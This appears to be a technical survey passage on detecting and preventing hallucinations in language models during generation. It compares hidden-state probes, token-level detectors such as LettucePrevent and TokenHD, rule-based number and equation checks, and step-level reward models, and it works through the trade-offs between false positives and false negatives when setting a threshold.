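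The special prompts alone add 12 points. They tell the model to rely on the passage and set the format of the answer, which matters a lot when answers are scored by the words they share with a reference. This score is also a poor measure of truth. In another listed failure, Token-Guard correctly named a genus of moth but lost the point because the reference gave the family. None of these results shows how many of the rejected tokens were wrong.

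The method is also slow. It averaged 113 seconds and 12,113 tokens per question across the test sets, compared with 10 seconds and 777 tokens for ordinary step-by-step prompting.

### Does a more complex probe help?

Liang and Wang replaced the linear probe, which can only add up evidence from separate activations, with a small multilayer neural network that can respond to combinations of them. On LongFact, the AUC rose from 0.90 to 0.95, but recall at a 10% false positive rate rose only from 0.69 to 0.70. On HealthBench, the linear probe had the higher AUC (0.96 against 0.95). The clearest gain was on TriviaQA, where recall at the same false positive rate rose from 0.17 to 0.69.

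The paper's AUC and accuracy columns are identical to four decimal places in every row. The two quantities measure different things, so at least one column is probably a copying error. The recall figures don't have this problem, and they give little reason to prefer the larger probe on long answers.

In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) offer an explanation for why simple probes do so well. They compared hidden states for matched pairs of correct and hallucinated examples in three models of about 7 billion parameters. Most of the difference was that hallucinated examples lay, on average, further along one direction than correct ones. Removing that direction reduced detection to chance.

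A classifier for two groups that differ in this way needs only a weighted sum. The standard choice of weights is

$$\mathbf{w} = \Sigma^{-1}(\boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{false}} - \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{true}})$$

where the $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ terms are the average hidden states of the two groups, and $\Sigma$ describes how the activations vary within each group. Multiplying by its inverse gives less weight to directions in which hidden states vary a lot anyway. With thousands of activations, $\Sigma$ is hard to estimate, and Lee and colleagues argue that complex probes mostly compensate for this difficulty. Ordinary logistic regression, which has the same form as the linear probe above, reached an AUC of 0.952 and matched or beat twelve alternatives. Matched pairs are a controlled setting, however, and long answers mix many topics and kinds of claim.

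*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) also concludes that the signal is roughly linear. Its linear and nonlinear probes all scored at least 0.997 on the HaluEval-QA question set and 0.90 to 0.93 on TruthfulQA. The very high HaluEval-QA scores suggest that the wrong answers in that set may differ from the right ones in style as well as in truth.

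Adding structure to a probe helps more when the probe has to combine many tokens. *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing* (2026) trains a probe to predict from the prompt alone whether the answer will be wrong. The probe learns which prompt tokens to weight most, and it beat linear probes by up to 23.1 AUC points.

*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to text as the model writes it. A first probe decides whether each token continues the same entity as the token before. A second probe reads the hidden states across the whole entity and estimates the probability that it is hallucinated. Tests on entities that someone has already marked skip the first step, but a live monitor has to find the entities itself. It can score an entity only once the entity is complete, which causes a short delay.

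They also used probes to reward Gemma-3-12B for withdrawing or correcting its errors. The complete system, which picks the best of 32 attempted corrections, hallucinated 58% less than the original model. Of those 58 points, 13 came from the corrections themselves and 10 from the model making fewer errors to begin with. The other 35 came from leaving the corrections in the text, where they influenced what the model wrote next.

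### Where transfer fails

Obeso and colleagues' probes did as well on HealthBench as on LongFact, but their training prompts already included medical topics. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) trained classifiers on individual neurons associated with hallucination, across six fields of knowledge and five models, and tested each classifier on every field. The classifiers performed worse outside the field they were trained on. Individual neurons may be more specialised than whole hidden states, so the result might not apply fully to ordinary probes. Someone building a legal monitor should still test it on legal text.

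Changing the prompt seems to matter less. *HACK* (2025) studied errors that models make although they know the right answer. It found that a linear probe trained on one way of provoking such errors lost less than 5% on the others, and that a probe trained on a dataset built for the specific model did better than one trained on general data. Whether a model knew the right answer depends on the model, unlike whether a citation exists, so the advantage of model-specific data needn't conflict with the easy transfer between models described above.

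If the generator learned something false from its training data, a probe could miss the resulting error, just as entropy does. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) tested both kinds of detector on errors caused by misleading correlations, and argues that such correlations undermine detection. For example, if most people with a certain surname in the training data came from one country, the model may state the wrong nationality for someone with that surname from elsewhere, with no internal sign of uncertainty.

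*Grounding Probes* (2026) puts the probe on an "observer", a separate model that reads the generator's text. The researchers trained the probe on RAGTruth and tested it on a different dataset, where the AUC was 0.84 to 0.94 on question answering, 0.68 to 0.80 on dialogue and 0.64 to 0.70 on summaries. The poor result on dialogue is understandable because RAGTruth contains no dialogue. RAGTruth does contain summaries, yet the AUC on the new dataset's summaries was 0.10 to 0.17 lower than on RAGTruth's. An observer also works with generators whose activations can't be accessed, such as those behind a commercial interface, but it again requires running a second model.

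## Scoring with a separately trained detector

If a monitor has to run a second model anyway, its builder can train that whole model to find errors. Such a detector marks hallucinated tokens in text and doesn't need access to the generator's activations. Its task is easiest when the generator has to stay within a supplied document, because the detector can read the same document and look for unsupported statements.

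### Checking candidate tokens against a source

Beccard (2026), in *Real-time Prevention of Factual Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, put a detector inside the decoding loop and compared each answer with one that the same generator wrote without it. The resulting system, *LettucePrevent*, takes four steps for each token:

1. Take the generator's $k$ most probable next tokens as candidates.
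2. Have the detector read the source and the text so far, and score each candidate as a continuation.
3. Subtract a large penalty from the logit of every candidate that the detector classifies as unsupported.
4. Let the generator choose from the adjusted probabilities.

In an invented example, the source says that the bridge opened in 1932, and the generator assigns probabilities of 60% to 1930, 30% to 1932 and 10% to 1923. If the detector flags the two wrong years, nearly all the probability moves to 1932, so the generator will almost certainly write the correct date. If the detector mistakenly flags only 1932, the penalty raises the probability of 1930 from 60% to about 86%.

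If the detector flags every candidate, penalizing them all equally leaves their order unchanged, but a token from outside the top $k$, which the detector hasn't checked, could then rank above them. Harary and colleagues prevent this by excluding every token outside their candidate set.

Running the detector at every token is slow, so the system skips the check when the generator's top candidate has a probability above a set threshold, which is 0.9 in the usage example in *LettucePrevent*. This saves a lot of time but lets through errors the generator is confident about. For example, a generator that gives the wrong year, 1930, a probability of 95% would write it unchecked, even if the source contains the right date.

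### Why the detector should read only leftwards

Many hallucination detectors are encoders, which represent each token using the tokens on both sides of it. This helps with finished text, but a monitor runs before the later tokens have been written. If an encoder was trained on complete answers, its training data had no examples that stop partway through, such as "The bridge opened in 19".

The detector that Beccard trained for *LettucePrevent* is a decoder with 68 million parameters. Each token's representation depends only on that token and those before it, so the detector's score for "opened" is the same whether the text stops there or continues. One pass over a complete training answer therefore trains the detector on every prefix of that answer at once.

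A decoder can also reuse its computation on earlier tokens, whereas an encoder has to reprocess the whole text because each new token changes the representations of all the others. For a 300-token answer about a 500-token document, checked after every token, a decoder that reuses its computation processes 800 tokens in total, while an encoder processes about 195,000.

Beccard tested three detectors, a decoder and two encoders, on growing text, using 450 prompts from RAGTruth. The decoder reached an F1 of 0.389 on hallucinated tokens, compared with 0.356 for LettuceDetect, a larger encoder, and 0.286 for TinyLettuce, an encoder of the same size as the decoder. The decoder took 11.6% less time than LettuceDetect and 37.3% less than TinyLettuce. These savings are far smaller than the token counts above would allow.

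*LettucePrevent* acknowledges that the detector's F1 of 0.389 is low. It reports a recall of at most 44.1%, so the detector misses more than half of the hallucinated tokens. If that recall and the F1 come from the same threshold, precision is about 35%, so roughly two of every three flagged tokens are supported.

#### The labels still look ahead

Limiting the detector to the text written so far fixes the mismatch in its input, but its training labels still depend on text that comes later. RAGTruth's annotators marked passages in finished answers, so if an answer says 1930 when the correct year is 1932, the "19" is labelled as hallucinated along with the rest of the number. A detector that learns to block that "19" also blocks the correct year.

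In 2025, Harary and colleagues published a collection of document-based answers with labels for prefixes. They cut RAGTruth summaries into about 213,000 prefixes, with labels that switch at the first error, as RIPA's do. They left out prefixes that stop partway through the first unsupported passage, because the annotations don't show whether those are already wrong. *LettucePrevent* later stated that, to its author's knowledge, no such collection existed.

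Their own detector is a decoder with 1 billion parameters. They trained it first on whole summaries and then on prefixes, updating only the last layer in the second stage. The second stage raised its F1 on unsupported prefixes from 27.5 to 47.6. For prefixes that covered less than the first third of a sentence, F1 rose from 4.9 to 27.0. The model attended only to earlier tokens in both stages, so the architecture can't explain the gain. A decoder trained to judge whole summaries still needs training on unfinished ones.

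Some training examples were summaries to which GPT-4 had added subtle errors, such as a "170-member parliament" when the parliament in the source had 120 members. Without these examples, the F1 was 44.7.

Harary and colleagues also read 60 of the detector's mistakes. Of the 30 supported prefixes that it wrongly flagged, only 4 were flagged mainly because the sentence was incomplete. In 13, the source supported the text only by inference. Of the 30 unsupported prefixes that it let through, incompleteness explained 1. This is encouraging for monitors, but the test left out prefixes that stop inside an error, which are probably the hardest to judge.

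### A rule that checks numbers

*LettucePrevent* can also run without a trained detector. In this mode, a pattern-matching rule rejects any number in digits that doesn't appear in the source. Beccard tested it on 942 requests for summaries:

| Generator | Unsupported numbers without the rule | With the rule | Change | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 68 | 23 | −66.2% | 5.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 157 | 22 | −86.0% | 9.0% |
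| Llama-2 7B | 71 | 25 | −64.8% | 5.8% |

This is a large effect for about half a second of added time per answer. It is smaller when the count includes numbers written as words, which the rule can't detect. Beccard reports an overall reduction of 51.9% to 64.8%. Some generators switch to words, so blocking "29" may produce "twenty-nine".

For each generator, 22 to 25 unsupported digits survived, though in principle none should have. Beccard considers beam search the most likely explanation, because it develops several versions of the text in parallel and can bring back a penalised token through another version. A skip threshold below 1 would also let through any number the generator writes with enough confidence.

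The count is a generous measure of success because it covers the same numbers that the rule blocks, which are those missing from the source. The usage example shows that these aren't the same as factual errors. Its source gives revenue of 2400 million in 2021 and 3100 million in 2022. The rule suppresses a correctly reported rise of 29%, as well as "2.4 billion", because neither number appears in the source. But if a summary wrongly gives 2400 million as the figure for 2022, the rule accepts it because 2400 does appear.

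The rule therefore suits tasks that copy figures from a document, such as extracting dates from a contract. It is a poor choice for financial analysis, where many useful numbers are calculated.

### The trained detector inside the loop

The detector for general factual errors gave much weaker results. The table shows how many unsupported passages a judge found in answers to 450 prompts, first without the detector and then with it. At a skip threshold of 1.00, the detector checks every token.

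| Generator | Skip threshold | Passages | Change | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.99 | 1,808 → 1,741 | −3.7% | 102% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.80 | 2,232 → 2,269 | +1.7% | 144% |
| Llama-2 7B | 1.00 | 2,837 → 2,082 | −26.6% | 742% |

Only the change on Llama-2 is statistically significant. An answer that took about 10 seconds without the detector took about 82 seconds with it, and the slowest took 251. A quarter fewer unsupported passages would not justify that wait for most applications.

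#### Is the tokenizer to blame?

Language models split text into tokens in different ways. One may write 1932 as "193" and "2", while another writes it digit by digit. A detector trained on the first scheme rarely encounters a number that stops at "19", but the second model produces one whenever it writes a year such as 1932. *LettucePrevent* attributes the failures on Qwen and Mistral to this kind of mismatch. Beccard trained the detector for the Llama-3.1 tokenizer and describes Llama-2 as the only generator that matches it.

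That explanation is doubtful because Llama-2 and Llama-3.1 have different tokenizers, with vocabularies of 32,000 and about 128,000 tokens respectively. Mistral 7B's tokenizer resembles Llama-2's much more closely, yet Mistral showed no benefit.

The generators differed in other ways too. Llama-2 was the only one checked at every token, and it had the most unsupported passages to begin with. Beccard chose each skip threshold in an earlier set of trials, so checking more often may not have helped the other two. A fair test would hold the skip threshold and decoding method fixed and change only the tokenizer.

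Harary and colleagues provide some evidence that a detector can help a generator from a different model family. They used their Llama-based detector to guide OLMo models, which have a different tokenizer. With a 1-billion-parameter OLMo generator, the share of summary sentences supported by the source rose by 7.8 percentage points on one news dataset and 6.5 on another, compared with 8.1 and 7.5 for a Llama generator of the same size. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo model improved less, by 2.3 and 2.4 points, but it made fewer errors to start with.

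Their system also differs in how it penalises a candidate. If the detector gives a candidate a probability $p$ of being supported, and $p$ is below 0.5, the system changes the candidate's logit by

$$\lambda \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength. With $\lambda = 1$ and $p = 0.4$, the candidate's weight relative to unpenalised tokens falls by a third. With $p = 0.1$, it falls to a ninth. A doubtful verdict therefore costs a token little, and the generator can still choose it if the alternatives are much less probable. A fixed large penalty gives the detector's uncertain verdicts the same force as its confident ones, which is risky when most of its flags are wrong.

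On Llama generators with 1 to 8 billion parameters, this method raised the share of supported sentences by 2.9 to 8.1 points and took 1.4 to 2.9 times as long as ordinary decoding. An older method, which writes and checks a complete trial summary for every candidate, took about 26 times as long as the prefix detector and helped less. On one dataset, a 3-billion-parameter generator with the detector slightly outperformed the 8-billion-parameter generator without it (82.4% against 81.5%) and used half the memory.

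#### A judge from the same family

In Beccard's experiment, the judge was LettuceDetect, which comes from the same project as the detector under test. If the two learned the same biases from similar training data, steering the generator away from text that one flags will also reduce the errors the other finds, whether or not the text becomes more accurate. The 26.6% reduction on Llama-2 could therefore overstate the improvement. *LettucePrevent* also reports that the judge found more errors in Llama-2's answers than in Mistral's, while RAGTruth's human annotations rank the two models the other way round, which is another reason to doubt the judge's scores.

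The same bias makes the other two results more telling. Even a sympathetic judge found no clear improvement on Qwen or Mistral. Harary and colleagues scored their summaries with a 7-billion-parameter fact-checking model and with GPT-4.1, neither of which had guided the generator. (How to choose an independent judge is part of testing a monitor.)

### TokenHD: detecting errors in reasoning

A mathematical solution usually has no source document that contains its intermediate results, so the detector has to determine whether each step follows from the previous ones. For this task, Min, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, trained TokenHD, a family of detectors with 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters.

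#### Labels from several critics

The researchers had GPT-4o-mini solve mathematics problems, then asked four other language models to quote every mistaken passage. Only 64% of the quotations matched the solution text exactly, so the researchers had one of the four models, o4-mini, correct the other quotations, which raised the share to 98%.

Each critic reads a solution several times. A token's score from that critic is the share of readings in which the token falls inside a quoted mistake. The final label is a weighted sum over the critics:

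$$\bar{a}_i = \sum_{k} w_k\, \bar{a}_i^{(k)}, \qquad \sum_k w_k = 1$$

Here $\bar{a}_i^{(k)}$ is critic $k$'s score for token $i$. The researchers fitted the weights $w_k$ on a small set of solutions with reference labels from stronger models, GPT-5 and o3. The critic o4-mini received a weight of about 0.60, GPT-4.1 about 0.30, QwQ-32B about 0.09, and the fourth critic almost zero. The labels' F1 against the reference was 60.2 with equal weights and 78.2 with the fitted weights.

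Because o4-mini's weight is above one half, a token that it marks in every reading passes the 0.5 threshold even if no other critic marks it. The other critics affect the result when o4-mini's readings disagree. Detectors trained on o4-mini's labels alone did worse, so the other critics' labels are still useful.

#### Making rare errors count

Most tokens in a solution are correct, so a detector can reach a low average loss by giving every token a low score. Min and colleagues counter this by weighting the two halves of the usual cross-entropy loss:

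$$\ell_i = -\big[\,w_{+}\,\bar{a}_i \ln \hat{s}_i + w_{-}\,(1-\bar{a}_i)\ln(1-\hat{s}_i)\,\big]$$

The detector's score for the token is $\hat{s}_i$. The weight $w_{+}$ is the share of tokens whose label is at or below a threshold, and $w_{-}$ is the share above it. In a 100-token solution with 5 hallucinated tokens, $w_{+}$ is 0.95 and $w_{-}$ is 0.05. A missed error then adds 19 times as much to the loss as an equally bad score on a correct token, and the two groups have the same total weight.

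Under this formula, the loss is zero for flawless solutions, because none of their tokens is above the threshold and $w_{-}$ is therefore 0. If the training code computes the weights separately for each solution, as the formula implies, the detector learns nothing from the flawless solutions that the researchers added. Averaging the weights over many solutions would solve this.

#### Two scores instead of one

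Min and colleagues report one score for faulty solutions and another for clean ones. The first is F1 on tokens. The second is the percentage of tokens that the detector leaves unflagged. These are the results on Math-500, a set of competition problems:

| Detector | Faulty solutions (F1) | Clean solutions (unflagged) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B before training | 9.9 | 98.9 |
| TokenHD-0.6B | 63.6 | 94.8 |
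| TokenHD-8B | 64.6 | 98.7 |
| QwQ-32B as critic | 55.1 | 99.8 |
| o4-mini as critic | 71.4 | 99.9 |

TokenHD-0.6B scores 94.8 on clean solutions, which means it wrongly flags 5.2% of their tokens, or about 16 in a 300-token solution. The 8B version wrongly flags about 4. The larger detector seems to do only slightly better on faulty solutions, so the main reason to run it is that it raises fewer false alarms on clean ones.

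TokenHD works less well on text unlike its training data. Trained only on mathematics, the 8B version had F1 scores of 49.4 and 41.3 on two sets of programming problems. Adding code to the training data raised these to 73.6 and 70.2. Adding training data helped much less when a different model generated the text. On Math-500 solutions by Gemini 2.0 Flash, F1 rose only from 41.4 to 42.5 after training on a mixture that included Gemini's solutions.

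A generator can't always repair an error that a detector has found. Min and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini its own wrong solutions and up to three attempts to correct each one. It corrected 16.9% of them when told only that the answer was wrong, and 19.9% when TokenHD had marked the suspect passages. With the reference labels in place of TokenHD's, it corrected 20.3%, so even a perfect detector would have added little on these problems.

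### Step-level reward models

The older way to locate errors in reasoning is to score whole steps, as the models of Zhang, Zheng and colleagues do. A step-level reward model can monitor text as it is written by checking each step when it ends, if the text has clear steps. Min and colleagues found that TokenHD-8B outperformed a step-level model with 72 billion parameters on Math-500, scoring 64.6 to its 34.6.

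Much of that gap probably comes from the unit of measurement. The researchers gave every token the score of its step, but the reference labels mark only the shortest passage that contains the error. If an error covers 10 of a step's 40 tokens, a step-level model that correctly flags the step gets 100% recall but only 25% precision, for an F1 of 0.40. The comparison shows that TokenHD marks errors more narrowly, but not which model catches more of them.

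The standard test for step-level models is ProcessBench. As *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) explains, the model has to identify the first wrong step or declare the whole solution correct. Its score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on faulty solutions and its accuracy on correct ones. A model with 50% on the first and 95% on the second scores 65.5, and one that never flags anything scores 0. The score is also called F1, although it isn't the usual F1, which is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

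### What TokenHD would need to run on prefixes

Min and colleagues designed TokenHD to check finished text. It builds on Qwen3 models, which process each token using only that token and the text before it. Unless training changed this, the detector can score a token as soon as the generator writes it, so its architecture isn't the main obstacle to using it during generation.

The labels are a bigger problem because the critics read each solution to the end. They could trace a wrong answer back to a step that looked harmless when it first appeared, while a monitor has only the text written so far. The researchers also discarded solutions that had a wrong answer but no passage the critics could fault. These may include the subtle errors that are hardest for a monitor to detect.

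Adapting the detector would require showing the critics solutions cut off at many points and asking what is already wrong at each one. Half-written expressions such as "12 × 4 = 4" would need their own rule, for the same reason as half-written years. The threshold of 0.5 would need to be reset on prefixes, and the evaluation would have to record how many tokens the generator writes between an error and the first flag, a delay the published scores don't measure.

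### Checking equations with code

Like numbers, equations in reasoning text can be checked by a rule. *Catch It Where It Happens* (Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer, 2026) describes a program that does this with ordinary algebra software while the model is still writing. The program picks out each completed equation, substitutes test values for the variables and compares the two sides. It tries to skip definitions and equations to solve, such as $x^2 + 2x + 1 = 0$, which aren't meant to hold for every value.

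If the two sides of an equation differ, the system keeps the equation but deletes everything the model wrote after it. It then adds a sentence in the model's own voice that points out the mismatch and proposes redoing the step. It can do this up to three times per problem. The system lets through any equation that the software can't evaluate.

On 2,700 problems in symbolic mathematics, accuracy rose from 62.4% to 68.0% for Qwen3-30B, from 45.2% to 48.2% for Gemma-4-12B and from 23.4% to 24.8% for Qwen3-4B. Answers became 6–7% longer. Each check took about 25 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, and the system discarded at most 16 tokens on average. Accuracy rose by 6 to 10 points on answers with a failed check and hardly changed on the rest.

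This is a better result than either trained detector has shown inside a decoding loop, but the method checks only what the software can calculate. It will not flag a misread question, a bad strategy or a correct calculation from a false premise.

### Steps that the model takes back

Models that reason at length often identify their own mistakes. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) gives the example of a model that writes 12 × 4 = 46, then "no, 48". A monitor for false statements should flag the first equation. But if the rest of the work is sound, the final answer will be correct, so the same flag is a false positive for a monitor meant to predict wrong answers. Stopping the model at 46 would discard a solution it was about to correct.

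The figures from Elimelech and colleagues suggest that this happens often. Without any intervention, Qwen3-30B got 37.6% of the answers wrong, yet at least 53% of its answers contained an equation that failed the check. So at least 15% of the answers were correct despite containing a failed equation, and these make up more than a quarter of the flagged answers. In some of them, the program may have misread the equation, or the model may have proposed it only for the sake of argument. In the others, the model either corrected the error or never relied on it.

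Step-level reward models handle such solutions badly. Yang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the First Error*, tested three of them on two sets of solutions, all with correct final answers. In one set every step was right, and in the other the model had made a mistake and corrected it. The table shows how often each reward model accepted the solution:

| Reward model | No mistakes | Mistake, then correction |
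|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 98% | 88% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 93% | 59% |
| MathShepherd-PRM-7B | 79% | 27% |

The training data explain part of the drop. The labels usually stop at the first error or stay bad after it, so the models are trained on few successful corrections. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) likewise notes that its own rule, which treats a whole solution as wrong if one step is wrong, fails once the reasoning can backtrack.

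Yang and colleagues instead label a later step wrong if it builds on an earlier mistake, even if its own logic is sound, and right if it corrects the mistake or starts afresh without error. In a separate test, their model accepted 81% of the correct steps, compared with 38% for MathShepherd and 35% for Skywork. The Qwen model accepted 97%, but over a third of the steps it accepted were wrong.

These rules still mark the original mistake as wrong. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) does the same in its labelling prompt, which marks a step incorrect if later reasoning had to repair it, even when the final answer was right. This labelling is right for a monitor that finds false steps. To predict whether the final answer will be correct, a monitor needs a second score for whether an earlier mistake is still affecting the reasoning.

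Lu, Pan and colleagues train both scores, and one of their examples puts numbers on the slow recovery described earlier. A model had to say when the author of "I think, therefore I am" lived. It identified Descartes, wandered into a confused account of his birthplace that included an invented town, then returned to the question and gave the right dates. The table shows its risk score for the prefix:

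| Step | 14 | 15 | 16 | 21 | 22 | 25 | 29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning currently off course? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Risk score | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.71 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the detector raises the flag one step late, at step 16, and still hasn't cleared it at the end, after eight correct steps in a row. Lu, Pan and colleagues call the first delay "detection lag" and the second "lingering time". Ordinary accuracy figures don't show either delay, because they score each step separately.

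The labels can also mark an error too late. In another example, a logic puzzle, the score jumped from 0.24 to 0.52 when the model wrongly called two compatible clues inconsistent. The annotator, Claude, had marked that step as correct and recorded the first error 12 steps later. The early flag was therefore a false positive under those labels, although the researchers read the text and judged that step wrong.

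How much a lingering flag matters depends on whether users see the reasoning. If they see only the final answer, the system can wait a few steps after a flag and intervene only if the mistake persists. If they read the text as it appears, they have already seen the invented town by the time the model gives the correct dates.

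## What false positives and false negatives cost, and where to set the threshold

Every monitor described so far flags some correct text and misses some errors. Raising the threshold reduces false flags but increases missed errors. The best setting depends on how common errors are, what the system does after a flag, and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

### What each mistake does to the answer

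A false positive adds time because the generator has to rewrite the rejected passage and the monitor has to recheck it. It also removes a correct statement, and the replacement may be worse if the generator was right by chance.

In *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, Akarlar (2026) drew 20 completions from Qwen2.5-1.5B for each of 61 prompts. Almost half of the prompts produced both correct and incorrect completions. On the mixed prompts used for further tests, a new completion was correct only 10.4% of the time. If a monitor wrongly rejected a correct completion on one of these prompts and drew again, it would lose the correct answer about nine times in ten.

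Akarlar also copied hidden states between runs of the same prompt. Copying a wrong run's state into a correct run caused errors in up to 87.5% of the correct runs, while copying in the other direction fixed at most 33.3% of the wrong ones. Akarlar concludes that it is easier to cause an error than to correct one. But the experiment had controls only for the corrections, and these prompts usually produced wrong answers even without the copying, so the true difference may be smaller.

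*Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) points out that deleting a flagged claim without replacing it may leave text that is of little use, and that asking a language model to smooth over the gaps brings back the risk of fabrication.

A false negative lets an error reach the reader, and later text may build on it. In GPT-4o's biographies, Zhao and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.1 between errors in neighbouring facts, and almost none between facts further apart. If 10% of facts are wrong, a correlation of 0.1 means a fact is wrong 19% of the time after a wrong fact and 9% after a right one. So each missed error causes at most about 0.1 further errors on average, and fewer if neighbouring facts go wrong for a shared reason. The harm is much greater when the missed error is the answer's opening conclusion.

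### The arithmetic for one answer

Suppose an answer contains 40 entities, 4 of them wrong, and the monitor has 70% recall at a 10% false positive rate. The best probes from Obeso and colleagues perform about this well on long answers.

- The monitor catches 4 × 0.7 = 2.8 errors on average and misses 1.2.
- It wrongly flags 36 × 0.1 = 3.6 correct entities.
- Its precision is 2.8 / 6.4, or about 44%.

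If the monitor's chances of catching each error are independent, it catches all four only 24% of the time. If people review the flags, they have an average of 6.4 to check per answer, and more than half of those are false. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) therefore recommends considering how many flags people can review, as well as the consequences of false positives, when choosing a threshold.

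Automatically replacing flagged entities can make the answer worse. If replacement repairs half of the wrong entities flagged and spoils half of the correct ones flagged, it removes 1.4 errors and adds 1.8. With the same flags, the answer gets worse whenever the share of correct entities spoiled is more than 78% of the share of wrong ones repaired.

Precision also depends on the share of entities that are wrong, $\pi$. With recall $R$ and false positive rate $F$,

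$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi)F}$$

The same monitor has a precision of 75% when 30% of entities are wrong, but only 12.5% when 2% are. So as the generator makes fewer errors, a larger share of the monitor's flags are false alarms.

### Repeated checks

If false flags are independent, the chance of at least one in this answer is $1 - 0.9^{36}$, or 98%. Cutting the false positive rate to 1% still leaves a 30% chance.

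In practice false flags cluster, for example when an answer turns to an obscure subject and the monitor gives every name a high score. Clustering leaves the average at 3.6 per answer but changes how the flags are spread:

| How false flags occur at a 10% rate | Answers with at least one | Average number in those answers |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 98% | 3.7 |
| In groups of six entities | 47% | 7.7 |
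| On all 36 entities or none | 10% | 36 |

If the same number of false positives are clustered in fewer answers, a system that stops at the first flag will stop fewer good answers, but a system that rewrites every flagged entity will still do the same total damage.

A false positive rate that is low per token can be high per answer. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) uses RAGTruth answers, which average about 120 tokens, so one false alarm per 100 correct tokens amounts to about one per clean answer. Itkin estimates that limiting false alarms to 1% of clean answers would require a rate near 0.01% per token if the tokens were independent. The scores of neighbouring tokens had a correlation of 0.94, so the real requirement is probably less strict.

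*SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how repeated checks affect filters for harmful content. Three filters had F1 scores of 92 to 95 on complete responses in a test set that includes models' reasoning. When the same filters checked each response repeatedly as it grew, they wrongly flagged 45–59% of the safe responses at least once. A related filter built for streaming text wrongly flagged 12.6%. Much of the problem therefore comes from training filters on finished text and running them on unfinished text, as with the harm classifiers discussed earlier.

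### A rule for rejecting text

Let $p$ be the probability that the current text is wrong and $q$ the probability that its replacement would be. An error costs $L$ more than correct text, and a rejection costs $c$ in time and computation. Keeping the text has an expected cost of $pL$, and replacing it has an expected cost of $qL + c$. Replacement is cheaper only when

$$p - q > \frac{c}{L}$$

Rejecting text is justified only if its risk score is high and the replacement is sufficiently less risky. The greater the downside of rejecting, the larger the difference in risk must be.

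Stopping is a third option. If giving no answer costs $a$, stopping is cheaper than keeping the text when $p > a/L$. The table uses $L = 10$, $c = 1$ and $a = 4$:

| Situation | $p$ | $q$ | Keep | Replace | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slip on a fact the model knows | 0.60 | 0.10 | 6.0 | **2.0** | 4.0 |
| Fact the model doesn't know | 0.90 | 0.88 | 9.0 | 9.8 | **4.0** |
| Text that is probably right | 0.05 | 0.05 | **0.5** | 1.5 | 4.0 |

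In the second row, the monitor is very probably right that the text is wrong, but another guess would be almost as bad. In an extreme case, some of Akarlar's prompts ask about invented things, such as "the Krasnov Effect in quantum mechanics", and 9 of the 22 such prompts produced a hallucination in all 20 samples. There is no true description to generate, so the system should stop or say that it can't confirm the effect exists.

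#### The replacement depends on the method

The value of $q$ depends on how the system picks the replacement. In the bridge example, the invented probabilities were 50% for 1932 (the correct year), 30% for 1930 and 20% for 1923. If the monitor rejects 1930 and the system draws again from the same distribution, the replacement is wrong half the time. If the system bans 1930 before drawing again, the replacement is wrong 20/70 of the time, or about 29%.

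Banning the rejected token looks better, but it makes false positives more expensive. If the monitor rejects 1932 and the system bans it, every replacement is wrong. Write $q_w$ for the chance that the replacement is wrong given that the original was wrong. For a fact with only one right answer, banning gives

$$q = p\,q_w + (1-p)$$

and the rule becomes

$$p > \frac{1 + c/L}{2 - q_w}$$

With $c/L = 0.1$ and $q_w = 0.29$, the monitor should reject text only when the risk of error is above 64%. The threshold rises to 100% when $q_w$ reaches 0.9, so a replacement isn't justified at any score when the generator hardly knows the fact.

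*Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates the risk that a new answer contains a hallucination by sampling repeated answers to the same prompt and maintaining a statistical bound on how often they contain one. Once the bound is acceptably low, the system returns the next answer. The guarantee assumes that the samples are independent, and each sample must be checked, so the method suits short answers better than individual tokens in a long one.

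### Stopping on short questions

Obeso and colleagues tested the simplest use of a monitor, which is to stop the model when the risk of an error is high. They used SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that models often get wrong. Their probe scored every token as the model answered. If any score passed a threshold $t$, the system stopped and returned an abstention such as "I don't know".

With no monitor, Llama-3.3-70B attempted 76.1% of the questions and got 27.9% of those right. With $t = 0.5$, it attempted 19.1% and got 50.4% right. Accuracy on attempted questions hides how many right answers the monitor threw away, so the table converts the published results for all five models into answers per 100 questions:

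| Model | Right answers | Wrong answers | Right answers lost | Wrong answers avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 21.2 → 9.6 | 54.9 → 9.5 | 55% | 83% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.0 → 1.1 | 8.1 → 1.1 | 46% | 86% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 5.5 → 2.9 | 24.0 → 4.7 | 48% | 80% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 5.4 → 2.1 | 54.4 → 7.1 | 61% | 87% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 4.4 → 1.3 | 75.0 → 9.9 | 71% | 87% |

Obeso and colleagues conclude that cutting errors by a meaningful amount also loses about half of the correct answers, which makes the method impractical where users expect both accuracy and helpfulness.

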